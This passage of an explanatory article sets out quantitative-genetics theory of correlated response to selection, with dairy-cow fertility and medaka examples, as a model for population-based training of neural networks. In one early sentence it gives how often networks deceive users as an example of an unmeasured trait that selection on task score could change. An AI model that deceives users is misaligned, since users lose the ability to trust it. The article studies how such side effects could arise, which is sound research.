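# Correlated response to selection as a model of population-based training of neural networks

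## How selecting on one trait changes another

Correlated response to selection is the change in one trait of a population caused by selection on another. Breeders observed it long before anyone could explain it. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin noted that pigeons with short beaks have small feet, and warned that anyone who breeds for one peculiarity will almost certainly alter other parts of the animal by accident. Quantitative genetics, the branch of biology that studies traits measured on a scale, later provided equations that predict the direction and size of the second trait's change per generation from a few measurable quantities.

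If someone keeps only the individuals that score best on one measure, generation after generation, what happens to their other traits?

The question also arises for neural networks, computer programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training (PBT), which trains many networks in parallel and from time to time replaces the weights and hyperparameters of a poorly scoring network with those of a better one. Hyperparameters are settings of the training procedure, such as the learning rate. PBT then makes a small random change to the copied hyperparameters and resumes training.

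An engineer who runs PBT picks networks by a task score, much as a farmer picks breeding stock by milk yield. Networks also have other traits, such as how often they deceive a user. A trait is unmeasured if nobody selects on it or tracks it during selection. Little published work applies breeding theory to PBT. Whether the theory can forecast an unmeasured trait there depends on whether PBT meets the assumptions used to derive its equations.

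### The breeder's equation

A phenotype is the measured value of a trait in an individual, such as litres of milk from a cow or the number of bristles on a fly. It depends on both genes and environment. The additive genetic value, or breeding value, written A, is the sum of the separate effects of the gene variants an individual carries. Sexually reproducing parents pass on this part of the genetic contribution dependably. Other genetic effects depend on particular combinations of variants, which mostly break up when eggs and sperm form.

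Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that comes from additive genetic differences:

h² = σ_A² / σ_P²

Here σ² is a variance, and the subscripts A and P mean additive genetic and phenotypic. A heritability of 0.3 means that additive genetic differences account for 30% of the phenotypic variance in the population and environment where it was measured. The same trait can have a different heritability in another population or environment.

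Two more quantities describe how hard the breeder selects. The selection differential, S, is the mean of the chosen parents minus the mean of the whole population before selection. To compare traits measured in different units, such as litres and bristle counts, breeders often divide S by the phenotypic standard deviation to get the selection intensity, i = S/σ_P. For a normally distributed trait, i is 1.27 when the breeder keeps the top 25%, 1.40 for the top 20%, and 2.06 for the top 5%.

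The response, R, is the mean of the offspring minus the mean of the population before selection. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a chapter of Walsh and Lynch's textbook on quantitative traits, derives it from a straight line. Suppose that an offspring's value depends on the average of its two parents as follows:

z_o = μ + b(z_mp − μ) + e

Here z_o is the offspring's value, μ the population mean, z_mp the average of the two parents' values, b the slope of the line, and e a scatter that averages zero. We average both sides over the selected parents only. The average of z_o − μ on the left is R, and the average of z_mp − μ on the right is S by definition. Since e averages zero, R = bS.

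It remains to find b. The slope of a regression is a covariance divided by a variance. Each parent passes half its genes to an offspring, so the covariance between the offspring and one parent is σ_A²/2, and the covariance with the average of two parents comes to the same figure. Averaging two unrelated parents halves the phenotypic variance, to σ_P²/2. Dividing one by the other leaves σ_A²/σ_P², which is h², and the result is the breeder's equation:

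R = h²S

In the chapter's example, a trait has a heritability of 0.3 and a mean of 30, and the breeder picks five parents with values of 45, 40, 35, 33 and 32. Their mean is 37, so S = 7 and the forecast response is 2.1. But the parent with the highest value leaves one offspring, while the two with the lowest values leave five each. Weighting the parents by their number of offspring cuts S to 4.7 and the forecast to 1.41. The same correction would apply to a PBT run in which one network is copied ten times and another once.

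### The correlated response

In the lecture notes *Selection on Multiple Traits*, Walsh (2021) extends the breeder's equation from the selected trait, X, to another trait, Y, in four steps.

1. The direct response in X is R_X = h_X² S_X. Since S_X = i σ_PX and σ_AX = h_X σ_PX, this equals i h_X σ_AX.
2. That response is a shift in the mean breeding value for X. To carry it over to Y, regress the breeding value for Y on the breeding value for X. The slope is Cov(A_X, A_Y)/σ_AX². The genetic correlation, r_A, is the same covariance divided by σ_AX σ_AY, so the slope equals r_A σ_AY/σ_AX.
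3. Multiply the slope by the response in X. The σ_AX terms cancel, which leaves i h_X r_A σ_AY.
4. Replace σ_AY with h_Y σ_PY.

The correlated response is therefore:

CR_Y = i h_X h_Y r_A σ_PY

(One of Walsh's slides prints the ratio in step 2 upside down. The final formula there is right.)

The intensity in this formula is the intensity of selection on X, because Y is not selected directly. The formula also uses h, the square root of the heritability, which is easy to miss when reading values from a table.

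Suppose that a breeder keeps the top 20% of animals on X, so that i = 1.40, with h_X = 0.6, h_Y = 0.3, r_A = −0.4 and σ_PY = 10. Then:

CR_Y = 1.40 × 0.6 × 0.3 × (−0.4) × 10 ≈ −1.0

Selecting on trait X lowers trait Y by about one unit per generation, a tenth of Y's standard deviation. Y has a heritability of only 0.09 in this example, so selecting on Y itself with the same intensity would shift it by 1.40 × 0.09 × 10, or about 1.3 units. The correlated response is therefore 80% as large as the direct response. In general, the ratio of the two is h_X r_A/h_Y, and when its absolute value exceeds one, selecting on X changes Y faster than selecting on Y does. Breeders use this when the trait they want is hard to measure precisely and a correlated trait is easy to measure.

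*The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* (LibreTexts) describes an experiment on stalk-eyed flies that shows a correlated response almost in isolation. In each generation, Wilkinson selected males by the ratio of eye-stalk length to body length, taking the ten highest of 50 in some lines and the ten lowest of 50 in others. He chose females at random. After ten generations, the ratio averaged 1.29 in males of the upward lines and 1.14 in males of the downward lines. The females had diverged too, to 0.90 and 0.82. If the additive variance is the same in both sexes, the ratio of the female divergence to the male divergence, 0.08/0.15 or about 0.53, estimates the genetic correlation between the male and female traits.

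### Why the genetic correlation matters and the phenotypic one can mislead

The phenotypic correlation between two traits, r_P, can be computed from measurements of those traits, but using it in place of r_A in the formula is a mistake. Walsh warns against a similar mistake, which is to apply the breeder's equation to a trait that was not itself selected. Suppose X has a heritability of 0.5 and Y one of 0.3, and the chosen parents exceed the mean by 10 on X. Because the two traits are phenotypically correlated, the same parents exceed the mean by 5 on Y. The breeder's equation applied to Y alone would give a response of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, but the true response could be positive, negative or zero.

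The trouble is that well-fed animals may be both large and healthy without any gene connecting the two. Choosing large parents then also picks out healthy ones, and the health stays behind with the feed. A phenotypic correlation mixes the genetic correlation with an environmental one, r_E, in proportions that depend on the heritabilities:

r_P = h_X h_Y r_A + √(1 − h_X²) √(1 − h_Y²) r_E

In the worked example, the genetic part of the measured correlation is 0.6 × 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.07. If the environmental correlation were +0.3, the environmental part would be +0.23, and the measured correlation would be about +0.16. Selection on X would lower Y by a unit per generation, even though an observer who saw that high-X animals tend to have slightly high Y would expect it to raise Y.

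Two traits can appear almost unrelated when measured and still be genetically correlated. *Genetic analysis of digital image derived morphometric traits of black tiger shrimp* reports a phenotypic correlation of +0.05 between body weight and condition factor, a measure of how heavy an animal is for its length. The environmental correlation was +0.16 and the genetic correlation was −0.63, with a standard error of 0.13. The predicted response of condition factor to selection on weight was therefore negative, at −0.09, compared with +0.34 for body length.

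How often this happens is less clear. According to Walsh, genetic and phenotypic correlations often have the same sign and roughly the same size. In *Korea4K*, a study of 4,157 Koreans, only two of the trait pairs with a significant genetic correlation had a phenotypic correlation of the opposite sign. One was waist size and creatinine, a waste product used to check kidney function. The agreement is weakest where heritability is low. In *Genomic Heritabilities and Correlations of 17 Traits Related to Obesity*, a Japanese study, each of the three traits with low heritability had genetic and phenotypic correlations with at least one other trait that differed by more than 0.3. Pairs with a phenotypic correlation near zero had widely varying genetic correlations. So a strong phenotypic correlation between two highly heritable traits is a fair first guess at r_A, but a phenotypic correlation near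 zero is poor evidence that selecting on one trait will leave the other unchanged.

Breeders estimate r_A by measuring X in one relative and Y in another, such as X in parents and Y in their offspring. Relatives raised apart share genes but not feed or chance events, so the covariance between X in one and Y in the other reflects inheritance. For a parent and its offspring, this covariance is half the covariance of the breeding values for X and Y.

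### Pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium

Genetic correlations have two main sources, pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium, and how long a correlation lasts depends on its source. In pleiotropy, one gene affects several traits, for example because its product acts at the start of two chemical pathways. Linkage disequilibrium is a non-random association between variants of different genes. For example, animals that carry a variant that raises X may also tend to carry a variant of another gene that lowers Y. Such an association can persist when the genes lie close together on a chromosome. Chebib and Guillaume (2021) point out in *Pleiotropy or linkage?* that chance, migration and mating between similar individuals can also create one.

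Recombination, the reshuffling of chromosome segments when eggs and sperm form, reduces linkage disequilibrium. In a large population that mates at random, an initial association D_0 falls to D_0(1 − c)^t after t generations, where c is the recombination rate between the two genes. For genes on different chromosomes, c is 0.5, and about 3% of the association remains after five generations. For genes close together on a chromosome, with c = 0.01, about half remains after 69 generations. Even a perfect correlation between linked variants in the founding animals will therefore decline, as *Detection of multiple quantitative trait loci and their pleiotropic effects* notes for pigs. Recombination does not break down a correlation caused by pleiotropy, because the same gene affects both traits.

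Chebib and Guillaume tested the theorist Russell Lande's claim that two genes so close together that recombination never separates them are nearly equivalent to one pleiotropic gene, which affects both traits. They simulated 5,000 individuals over 50,000 generations, with 120 pairs of linked genes in some runs and 120 pleiotropic genes in others. Even without recombination inside the pairs, the linked genes maintained a lower genetic correlation, and the gap grew as the mutation rate fell. A linked pair needs two mutations to change both traits, while a pleiotropic gene can change both with one.

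Forecasters can therefore expect a correlated response that depends on linkage disequilibrium to last only a limited time. According to *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations*, a change in the direction of selection can shorten that time further, whereas correlations from pleiotropy persist across generations.

In sexual populations, recombination breaks up accidental associations between gene variants, known as linkage disequilibrium. When parents copy themselves whole, there is no recombination, and these associations can last as long as the lineage does. Even then, they need not be the larger source of covariance between traits. *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* included asexual populations in its simulations and shuffled gene variants among the 1,000 individuals of each population, which destroys linkage disequilibrium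 but leaves pleiotropy, the effect of one gene on several traits, intact. In populations that had evolved in correlated environments, pleiotropy accounted for most of the covariance.

Copying also changes the breeder's equation. A clone inherits the effects of particular combinations of variants as well as the additive effects, so *Short-term Changes in the Mean* replaces h² with H², the share of variance due to all genetic differences, giving R = H²S. For one generation, selection among clones gains at least as much as selection among sexual animals with the same variances. After that, the gains shrink quickly because selection removes genetic variation and only mutation restores it. PBT copies a network's weights in full, so in this respect it is more like selection among clones than cattle breeding.

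### Many traits at once: the G matrix and Lande's equation

Selection seldom acts on a single trait. Lande's equation covers any number of them:

Δz = Gβ

Δz is the list of changes in the trait means over one generation. The G matrix is the table of heritable variances (on its diagonal) and heritable covariances (off it). β is the list of selection gradients. A trait's gradient is the slope of relative fitness on that trait with the other traits in the analysis held constant, where relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. For two traits the equation reads:

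Δz_X = G_XX β_X + G_XY β_Y

Δz_Y = G_XY β_X + G_YY β_Y

The correlated responses come from the G_XY terms. If G_XY is zero, selection on X does not change Y, even if the two traits are strongly correlated in the measured animals.

To put the earlier example in this form, we also need a standard deviation for X, say 10. Then G_XX = (0.6 × 10)² = 36, G_YY = (0.3 × 10)² = 9, and G_XY = −0.4 × 6 × 3 = −7.2. Keeping the top 20% on X corresponds to a gradient of β_X = i/σ_PX = 0.14. The table shows the results of combining that gradient with three gradients on Y.

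| Selection on Y | β_X | β_Y | Change in X | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0 | +5.04 | −1.01 |
| Weakly upward | 0.14 | 0.05 | +4.68 | −0.56 |
| Just enough to hold Y still | 0.14 | 0.112 | +4.23 | 0 |

With no selection on Y, Y changes by −1.0, as in the single-trait formula. In the middle row, Y falls even though selection favours higher values of it. Keeping Y constant reduces progress in X by about a sixth, and in practice somewhat more, because a breeder who selects on both traits can rarely keep the full gradient on X. Breeders balance traits in this way with a selection index, a weighted sum of trait values, but they can do so only for traits that somebody measures.

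Wild birds show the effect in the middle row with the signs reversed. LibreTexts describes 634 medium ground finches, one of Darwin's finches, measured in 1976. Only 15% lived to 1977, and the survivors were heavier, with longer and deeper bills. The selection gradients were +0.48 for weight, +0.53 for bill depth and −0.14 for bill length, so direct selection on length was, if anything, for shorter bills. Mean bill length nevertheless rose from 10.63 to 10.95 millimetres in the next generation. Bill length had a genetic correlation of 0.95 with weight and 0.90 with bill depth.

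Predicting each trait's response separately can be very inaccurate when traits are correlated. In Walsh's example, the parents differ from the population mean by −10 for oil, +10 for protein and +100 for yield. Three separate breeder's equations predict responses of −4.5, +2.7 and +35.3, while the full equation predicts −13.6, +12.3 and +65.1. Direct selection in this example is against protein, which rises anyway because of its connections with the other two traits.

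### The Price equation, which needs no genes

The argument so far has relied on breeding values and chromosomes, which neural networks don't have. We can extend it to networks with Price's equation, an identity that George Price published in 1970 and generalised in 1972. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives it from bookkeeping alone, so it doesn't depend on genetics.

Any collection of things can serve as the parents. Parent i makes up a fraction q_i of the collection and has trait value z_i. The members of a later collection are the offspring, and each is assigned to exactly one parent. The offspring of parent i make up a fraction q_i′ of the later collection, and their average trait value is z_i + Δz_i. The fitness of parent i is w_i = q_i′/q_i. Because both sets of fractions sum to one, the average fitness is one.

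The later mean is the sum of q_i w_i (z_i + Δz_i), and the earlier mean is the sum of q_i z_i. Subtract the earlier mean from the later one and group the terms:

Δz̄ = [E(wz) − E(z)] + E(wΔz)

Since E(w) = 1, the bracket equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the definition of a covariance. That gives the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when individuals with high trait values leave more offspring. The other part is the transmission term, which is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by how many offspring each parent has.

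The derivation needs two collections and a rule that assigns offspring to parents. It does not assume genes, sex or linear inheritance, so researchers have used the equation far from genetics. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) lists applications that range from ecology to the selection of music loops. The rule is sometimes hard to define. When an animal learns by trial and error, for example, it is far from clear what should count as parents and offspring. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) tries to solve this problem. The rule is easy to define in PBT because every network either continues from its own earlier state or starts from a copy of one other network, and the computer can log which.

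The equation can be applied to a hypothetical population of four networks. An unmeasured trait has values of 8, 7, 5 and 4, with a mean of 6. The network at 8 has the best task score and the network at 4 has the worst. PBT overwrites the worst with a copy of the best, so the fitnesses are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean rises to 7, so the selection term is +1. If further training then lowers the trait by 0.5 in every network, the transmission term is −0.5 and the total change is +0.5.

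The breeder's equation is a special case of the Price equation. For a measured trait, the selection term equals the selection differential S, a result known as the Robertson–Price identity. If the response is h²S, the transmission term must be h²S − S, or −(1 − h²)S. This term represents the part of the parents' superiority that the offspring don't inherit. With S = 7 and h² = 0.3, selection adds 7 and transmission removes 4.9, leaving the 2.1 of the earlier example. In PBT, the clearest counterpart of this loss occurs when a network scores well by chance, because its copy inherits its weights but not the part of the score that was due to luck.

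Lande's equation follows from the selection term of the Price equation. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives it by fitting a least-squares line of fitness on the trait values, which turns the covariance of fitness with the traits into the covariance matrix of the trait values multiplied by a list of slopes. G replaces this matrix when only the additive part passes to offspring. Frank then applies the equation to learning algorithms, and cites PBT as a case in which the outer loop copies what each network has learned in the inner loop, whereas biological parents would pass on only what they were born with. This is the closest published link between breeding theory and PBT. Using it to forecast the change in an unmeasured trait is an inference from the equations, and nobody seems to have published a test of it.

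The Price equation is so general that it predicts nothing by itself. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the old joke in which a football player says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts this limitation but defends the equation as a definition of selection. In PBT, the equation holds for any change that has already occurred in the population of networks, but forecasting a change requires something like a G matrix, along with the assumptions that make a G matrix usable.

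### What the forecast assumes

The breeder's equation, the correlated-response formula and Lande's equation all depend on conditions that *Short-term Changes in the Mean* describes. One is that many genes affect each trait, each with a small effect. Selection then changes the frequency of any single variant only slightly, and the heritable variance stays close to its starting value. A variant with a large effect can spread through the whole population in a few generations, which eliminates the variance it contributed.

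Another condition is that inheritance is linear, so that offspring values fall, on average, on a straight line against parental values. If the line bends, the parents' mean no longer determines the offspring's mean. For example, two average parents have the same mean as one very high and one very low parent, but their offspring can differ. The slope must also be the same for everyone, or the forecast must allow for the differences. In one laboratory population of fruit flies, the regression of sons on fathers had a slope of only 0.13, against 0.32 to 0.40 for the other combinations of parent and offspring. Selecting fathers with two more bristles than average and mothers with one fewer would be expected to raise the number in daughters by 0.48 and lower it in sons by 0.13, even though selection favored more bristles in males and fewer in females.

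The forecast also requires a stable G matrix, which limits it to a few generations. A single round of selection already changes the heritable variances by creating some linkage disequilibrium. Over longer periods, the frequencies of the variants shift too, and the resulting changes in variance are, according to the chapter, extremely difficult to predict. The theory therefore gives little support for multiplying the worked example's −1.0 by 30 to forecast the change over 30 generations. Even in the short run, the equations give only an expected change, and with few parents, drift scatters the actual outcomes around it.

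The selection gradients are correct only if the analysis includes every trait that is both under direct selection and correlated with the traits of interest. If one is left out, its effect is attributed to another trait.

Finally, the breeder's equation assumes that the mean would not change without selection. This is usually nearly true for a herd on steady feed. In PBT it fails at every step, because each network keeps training between copying events, and its traits can change even without selection. That change belongs to the transmission term, and neither h² nor r_A contains any information about it.

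## Dairy cows: milk yield rose and fertility fell

Holstein dairy cattle in the United States provide one of the longest records of an unwanted correlated response. Until 1977, the national genetic evaluation, which ranks bulls and cows by their estimated breeding values, covered only milk and fat yield. Annual milk yield rose 79%, from 6,309 kg per cow in 1964 to 11,324 kg in 2004 (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019, *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*). Over the same period, the time cows took to conceive increased by about 30 days.

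Breeders measure this delay as days open, the number of days from calving to the next pregnancy. They also use daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that become pregnant in each 21-day cycle. VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004), in *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*, convert one to the other with a straight line:

pregnancy rate = 0.25 × (233 − days open)

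An average of 133 days open therefore corresponds to a pregnancy rate of 25%, and every four additional days open lower the rate by one percentage point. Norman, Guinan and colleagues report in *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs* that Holstein days open rose by 37 days between 1960 and 2000. That increase corresponds to a drop in pregnancy rate of about nine percentage points.

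Farms already had the calving dates needed to detect the decline. American breeders did not evaluate fertility routinely, because its heritability is only about 0.04. According to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, they also expected better management to make up for any genetic loss. In 1986, the geneticist A. E. Freeman warned that continued selection for production might impair reproduction so much that breeders would have to select for it too. Denmark, Finland and Sweden have included fertility in their breeding index since 1994, according to *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population*. The United States released its first national fertility evaluation in February 2003, when at least 13 other countries already had one. That August it added fertility to net merit, an index of the profit a cow earns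 over her lifetime.

Fertility then improved. Norman and colleagues report that the average interval between calvings fell from 409 days for Holsteins that first calved in 2010 to 397 days for those that first calved in 2019. Between 2010 and 2020, the time from first to last insemination fell from 62 to 38 days, and the number of inseminations per pregnancy fell from 2.5 to 2.0. Farmers did not inseminate earlier, as the first insemination came 81 days after calving in 2010 and 83 days after in 2020.

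### How much of the decline was genetic

Feeding and management changed over the same decades, but breeders can separate their effects from those of selection by keeping an unselected line of animals. Since 1964, the University of Minnesota has kept an unselected line of Holsteins alongside a line selected for milk, under the same management. Yield and pregnancy rate stayed level in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trend in both. Ma and colleagues conclude that management cannot be the main cause of the decline in fertility. This is good evidence, but it comes from two lines at one station, and chance may account for some of the gap between them.

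The other way is to fit a statistical model that treats each cow's record as the sum of her breeding value, the effect of her herd and season, and other influences such as age and chance. The model compares cows in the same herd and management group, and uses pedigrees to combine information from relatives. Bulls with daughters in many herds and years link the groups. Averaging the estimated breeding values by year of birth gives the genetic trend, and the rest of the change in the raw records is due to management and environment.

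VanRaden and colleagues found that the genetic trend explained only about 40% of the rise in days open, whereas Norman and colleagues attributed around 75% of it to selection for yield. The Minnesota comparison suggests an even larger share.

The correlated-response formula gives a rough estimate of how much selection for milk yield raised days open. VanRaden and colleagues estimated a heritability of 0.264 for milk yield and 0.037 for days open, with a genetic correlation of 0.38 between them. If breeders selected the top 20% of animals for milk yield, and days open had a standard deviation of 75 days, days open would rise by about 3.9 days per generation. Four generations would produce roughly 40% of the observed rise, and seven would produce 75%. Either number of generations is possible in forty years, so the formula gives the right direction and order of magnitude but can't determine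 what share of the rise came from selection for milk yield.

The genetic correlation is uncertain. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, collected estimates for first-lactation cows that ranged from 0.37 to 0.68. Some of this correlation may reflect farmers' decisions, because farmers may inseminate their best milkers later. The number of inseminations per pregnancy depends less on when the farmer starts, and its genetic correlation with yield was also positive, ranging from 0.12 to 0.67. But farmers may also give good milkers more attempts, so their decisions may affect this measure too. A US estimate from 2014, cited in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, put the genetic correlation between pregnancy rate and protein yield at only −0.18.

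A recent revision of the US evaluations shows how much the estimated genetic trend depends on the model. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which runs the evaluations, explains the change in *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026). The old formula assumed that every herd began inseminating 50 days after calving. Many farms now choose a different waiting period, and the old model counted some of the effects of that choice as genetic. Under the revised model, the genetic trend for pregnancy rate is rising, rather than flat or falling as before. *Modern Herds, Modern Hurdles* (McWhorter, 2025) reports that the estimated heritability rose from 1.4% to 2.9%. The ranking of bulls also changed, and CDCB gives correlations of 0.74 to 0.83 between the old and new rankings for pregnancy rate. The revision mainly concerns changes in farm practice over the past 20 to 25 years,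 so it does not overturn the Minnesota result.

Management also contributed to the recovery. According to *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds*, observed pregnancy rates have risen faster than genetic merit since 2000, partly because farmers adopted timed insemination, which uses hormones to schedule ovulation. Genes still make a large difference when management is the same. In herds that used one reproductive programme for all cows, first-lactation cows in the top quarter for genetic merit became pregnant after 165 days, compared with 195 days in the bottom quarter. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* describes a more direct test, in which Irish researchers bred cows for high or low genetic merit for calving interval and obtained two groups with diverging fertility.

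### Why milk and fertility might compete

The genetic correlation between milk yield and fertility does not explain why the two are linked. Rauw and colleagues favour resource allocation as the explanation. An animal has limited energy and nutrients, and whatever it uses for one process is unavailable for others. Fitness is the product of several components, such as the number of litters and the size of each.

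A product of this kind is largest when the split is balanced. If two components each grow in proportion to their share of resources, an even split gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while an 80:20 split gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Natural selection favours the balanced split because it acts on the product. A breeder who selects on one component moves the split away from balance. Rauw and colleagues expect traits outside the breeding goal to lose resources first, so their account is directly relevant to unmeasured traits.

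An energy deficit could plausibly link higher milk yield to lower fertility in cows. In early lactation, a high-yielding cow usually takes in less energy than she uses and draws on her body fat. In one study, the first ovulation came on average ten days after the deficit was at its largest. In another experiment, cows sired by high-merit bulls gave more milk over 26 weeks than unselected cows (5,540 kg against 5,007 kg) and were slightly thinner.

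Selection experiments give mixed support. Rauw and colleagues list four that compared the fertility of selected dairy cows with that of unselected ones:

- Among 20 Holsteins, selected cows averaged 217 days open and unselected cows 74.
- Among about 1,000 Jerseys, the averages were 110 and 99 days.
- Two other Holstein experiments, with 625 and 187 animals, found no significant difference in the fertility measures they compared.

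The largest effect therefore comes from the smallest experiment. The evidence is stronger in broiler chickens, which breeders selected intensely and over short generations, almost entirely for body weight. By 42 days of age, 9.7% of a 1991 commercial strain had died, compared with 2.2% of a line descended from 1957 birds. The two did not come from the same original population, so some of the difference may predate the selection.

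The resource account implies that the genetic correlation can change, because both traits can increase together when resources are plentiful and compete only when resources run short. Consistent with this, data from before 1970 show little or no association between yield and poor fertility, while studies after 1975 report one more often. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* notes that better feeding can relieve the competition until resources become limiting again. A forecast that uses a fixed r_A does not account for these changes in the correlation.

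This flexibility also makes the account hard to refute, because it fits either a positive or a negative correlation unless someone measures the resources. According to *Impact of Genetic Selection on Female Fertility*, inadequate body condition appears to harm fertility more than high yield does, so a cow that produces a lot of milk without becoming thin may still breed well. A genetic correlation of 0.38 means that milk accounts for only 0.38², or 14%, of the heritable variance in days open. Breeders can use the other 86% to improve fertility without lowering yield.

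Some of the correlation may come from linkage between genes rather than competition for energy. Ma and colleagues found 198 genes with known fertility functions in or near the parts of the genome that selection had changed. In those regions, the effects of gene variants on milk and on pregnancy rate were more negatively correlated than in the genome as a whole. They suggest that fertility-reducing variants spread because they sat close to variants that raise yield. If so, this part of the correlation is due to linkage disequilibrium, which recombination can gradually break down, and is not an unavoidable trade-off.

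### The selection index

Breeders who want both milk and fertility need a rule for weighing a cow's record on one against her record on the other. H. Fairfield Smith published such a rule for plants in 1936, and Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, developed it for animals. The breeder scores each animal with a selection index, I. The aim is to improve its net merit, H, which is a sum of its breeding values, each multiplied by what a unit of that trait is worth. The best weights minimise the average squared difference between H and I:

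E(H − I)² = aᵀGa − 2bᵀGa + bᵀPb

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives Pb = Ga, and therefore:

b = P⁻¹Ga

- b is the list of index weights to apply to the measurements.
- P is the table of phenotypic variances and covariances, and P⁻¹ is its inverse.
- G is the G matrix from Lande's equation.
- a is the list of economic values, one per trait.

We can work through an example with the 2004 estimates. Measuring each trait in phenotypic standard deviations makes both phenotypic variances 1, and their covariance equals the phenotypic correlation of 0.11. The heritable variances are then the heritabilities, 0.264 and 0.037, and the heritable covariance is 0.38 × √(0.264 × 0.037) = 0.0376. Suppose that the breeder values one standard deviation fewer days open as highly as one standard deviation more milk, so that a is (1, −1). With M for milk and D for days open, the equations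 are:

b_M + 0.11 b_D = 0.264 − 0.0376 = 0.226

0.11 b_M + b_D = 0.0376 − 0.037 = 0.0006

The solution is b_M = 0.229 and b_D = −0.025. Although the breeder values the two traits equally, the index weights milk about nine times as heavily because a single record of days open contains so little information about a cow's genes. The table shows the expected change per generation when the breeder keeps the top 20%, again assuming a standard deviation of 75 days for days open.

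| Selection on | Weights (milk, days open) | Change in milk, standard deviations | Change in days open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk only | 1, 0 | +0.37 | +3.9 days |
| Index with equal values | 0.229, −0.025 | +0.37 | +3.5 days |
| Restricted index | 1, −1.015 | +0.24 | 0 |

Adding fertility to the index barely slows the decline in fertility in this example. The breeder would have to value a standard deviation of days open about four times as highly as a standard deviation of milk yield to stop days open from rising. The same algebra applies to selecting networks on two scores.

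### Holding one trait still

In 1959, Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog showed how to hold a trait constant without searching for the right economic value. Their restricted index requires the covariance between the index and the trait's breeding value to be zero. In the dairy example:

0.0376 b_M + 0.037 b_D = 0

The weight on days open must therefore be −1.015 times the weight on milk. With only two traits, this condition fixes the ratio of the weights, and the economic values drop out. With more traits, the breeder starts from the ordinary weights, b, and subtracts the part that would change the restricted traits:

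b_R = b − P⁻¹C(CᵀP⁻¹C)⁻¹Cᵀb

Here C contains the columns of G that belong to the restricted traits.

In the example, the restriction reduces progress in milk by 36%. Most of that loss comes from poor information about the animals' breeding values. If the breeder knew every animal's true breeding values, the loss would be 1 − √(1 − 0.38²), or 7.5%. If bulls were judged by the average records of 100 daughters each, it would be about 14%. Each additional restriction either reduces progress further or leaves it unchanged.

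The method also depends on a correct estimate of the genetic correlation. If the true correlation were 0.5 but the breeder used 0.38, days open would still rise by about 0.9 days per generation.

US breeders do not hold fertility constant in this way. CDCB's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) reports that pregnancy rate had only 2.1% of the emphasis in net merit as of April 2025. But selection on other traits can help fertility. Productive life, a measure of how long a cow stays in the herd, entered the US evaluation in 1994 and has a genetic correlation of −0.59 with days open. VanRaden and colleagues suggest that selection for productive life may explain why the Holstein genetic trend in fertility became nearly flat after 1994, almost a decade before direct selection on fertility began.

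### What made the repair possible

Breeders could reverse the decline because farms had recorded fertility long before anyone selected on it. The first national evaluation used more than 40 million calvings since 1960, so VanRaden and colleagues could reconstruct four decades of genetic change.

Accurate records can still produce biased estimates if the best results arrive first. A young bull's most fertile daughters calve first, so his early records overstate his daughters' fertility. Under the old system, more than 55% of bulls received a lower fertility estimate at every update from December 2023 to December 2024. CDCB now waits until a cow is about 36 months old before using her records.

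Reversing the decline also required heritable variation in fertility. Ma and colleagues found that 40 years of selection had changed the frequency of about 40% of the gene variants they examined by at least ten percentage points, but they found no variant that selection had carried to fixation, where every animal has it. Active Holstein bulls still range from −5.3 to +5.7 points in their daughters' expected pregnancy rate, a difference of about 44 days open. If selection for milk had eliminated the variants that favour fertility, breeders would have seen the decline in the same records but would have had to bring in other cattle to reverse it genetically.

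## Fish and foxes: testing the forecast against chance

For dairy cattle, the correlated-response formula gave the right direction and a plausible size for the rise in days open, but only in hindsight. A stricter test is to estimate the G matrix, forecast the response, select for several generations and compare the result with the forecast. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* (Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues, 2020) reports that in such experiments the equations forecast the short-term response of a single selected trait well, and usually get at least the direction of correlated responses right. They are less reliable when selection acts on several traits at once. This was the case in the team's own experiment on medaka, a small Japanese fish, and the forecast failed.

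### Medaka selected for size

The researchers started with 100 wild medaka from Kiyosu in Japan. After two generations of random mating in the laboratory, they divided the descendants into a Large line, a Small line and a Control line, each with 15 breeding pairs. They then applied selection for six generations and recorded the parents, length and maturity of 5,285 fish.

The researchers selected fish twice in each generation. At 60 days of age, they kept ten of about 15 families per line, choosing those with the greatest average length in the Large line, those with the smallest in the Small line, and random families in the Control line. At about 75 days, they chose two males and two females from each of these families by the same rule. They bred only mature fish, partly because they could not tell the sex of immature ones by eye.

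The maturity rule meant that the experiment selected on maturity as well as length. Longer fish are more often mature, so even the Control parents, chosen without regard to length, were 0.68 mm longer than average (Renneville, Millot and colleagues, 2020, *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size. I*). The Large parents were 2.05 mm longer than average and the Small parents 1.06 mm shorter.

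In standard deviation units, the selection gradients in the Small line were −0.83 for length and +0.76 for maturity, because its parents had to be short but mature. In the Large line, they were +1.39 for length and −0.55 for maturity. The maturity gradient was negative because the selected fish were mature less often than expected for such long fish.

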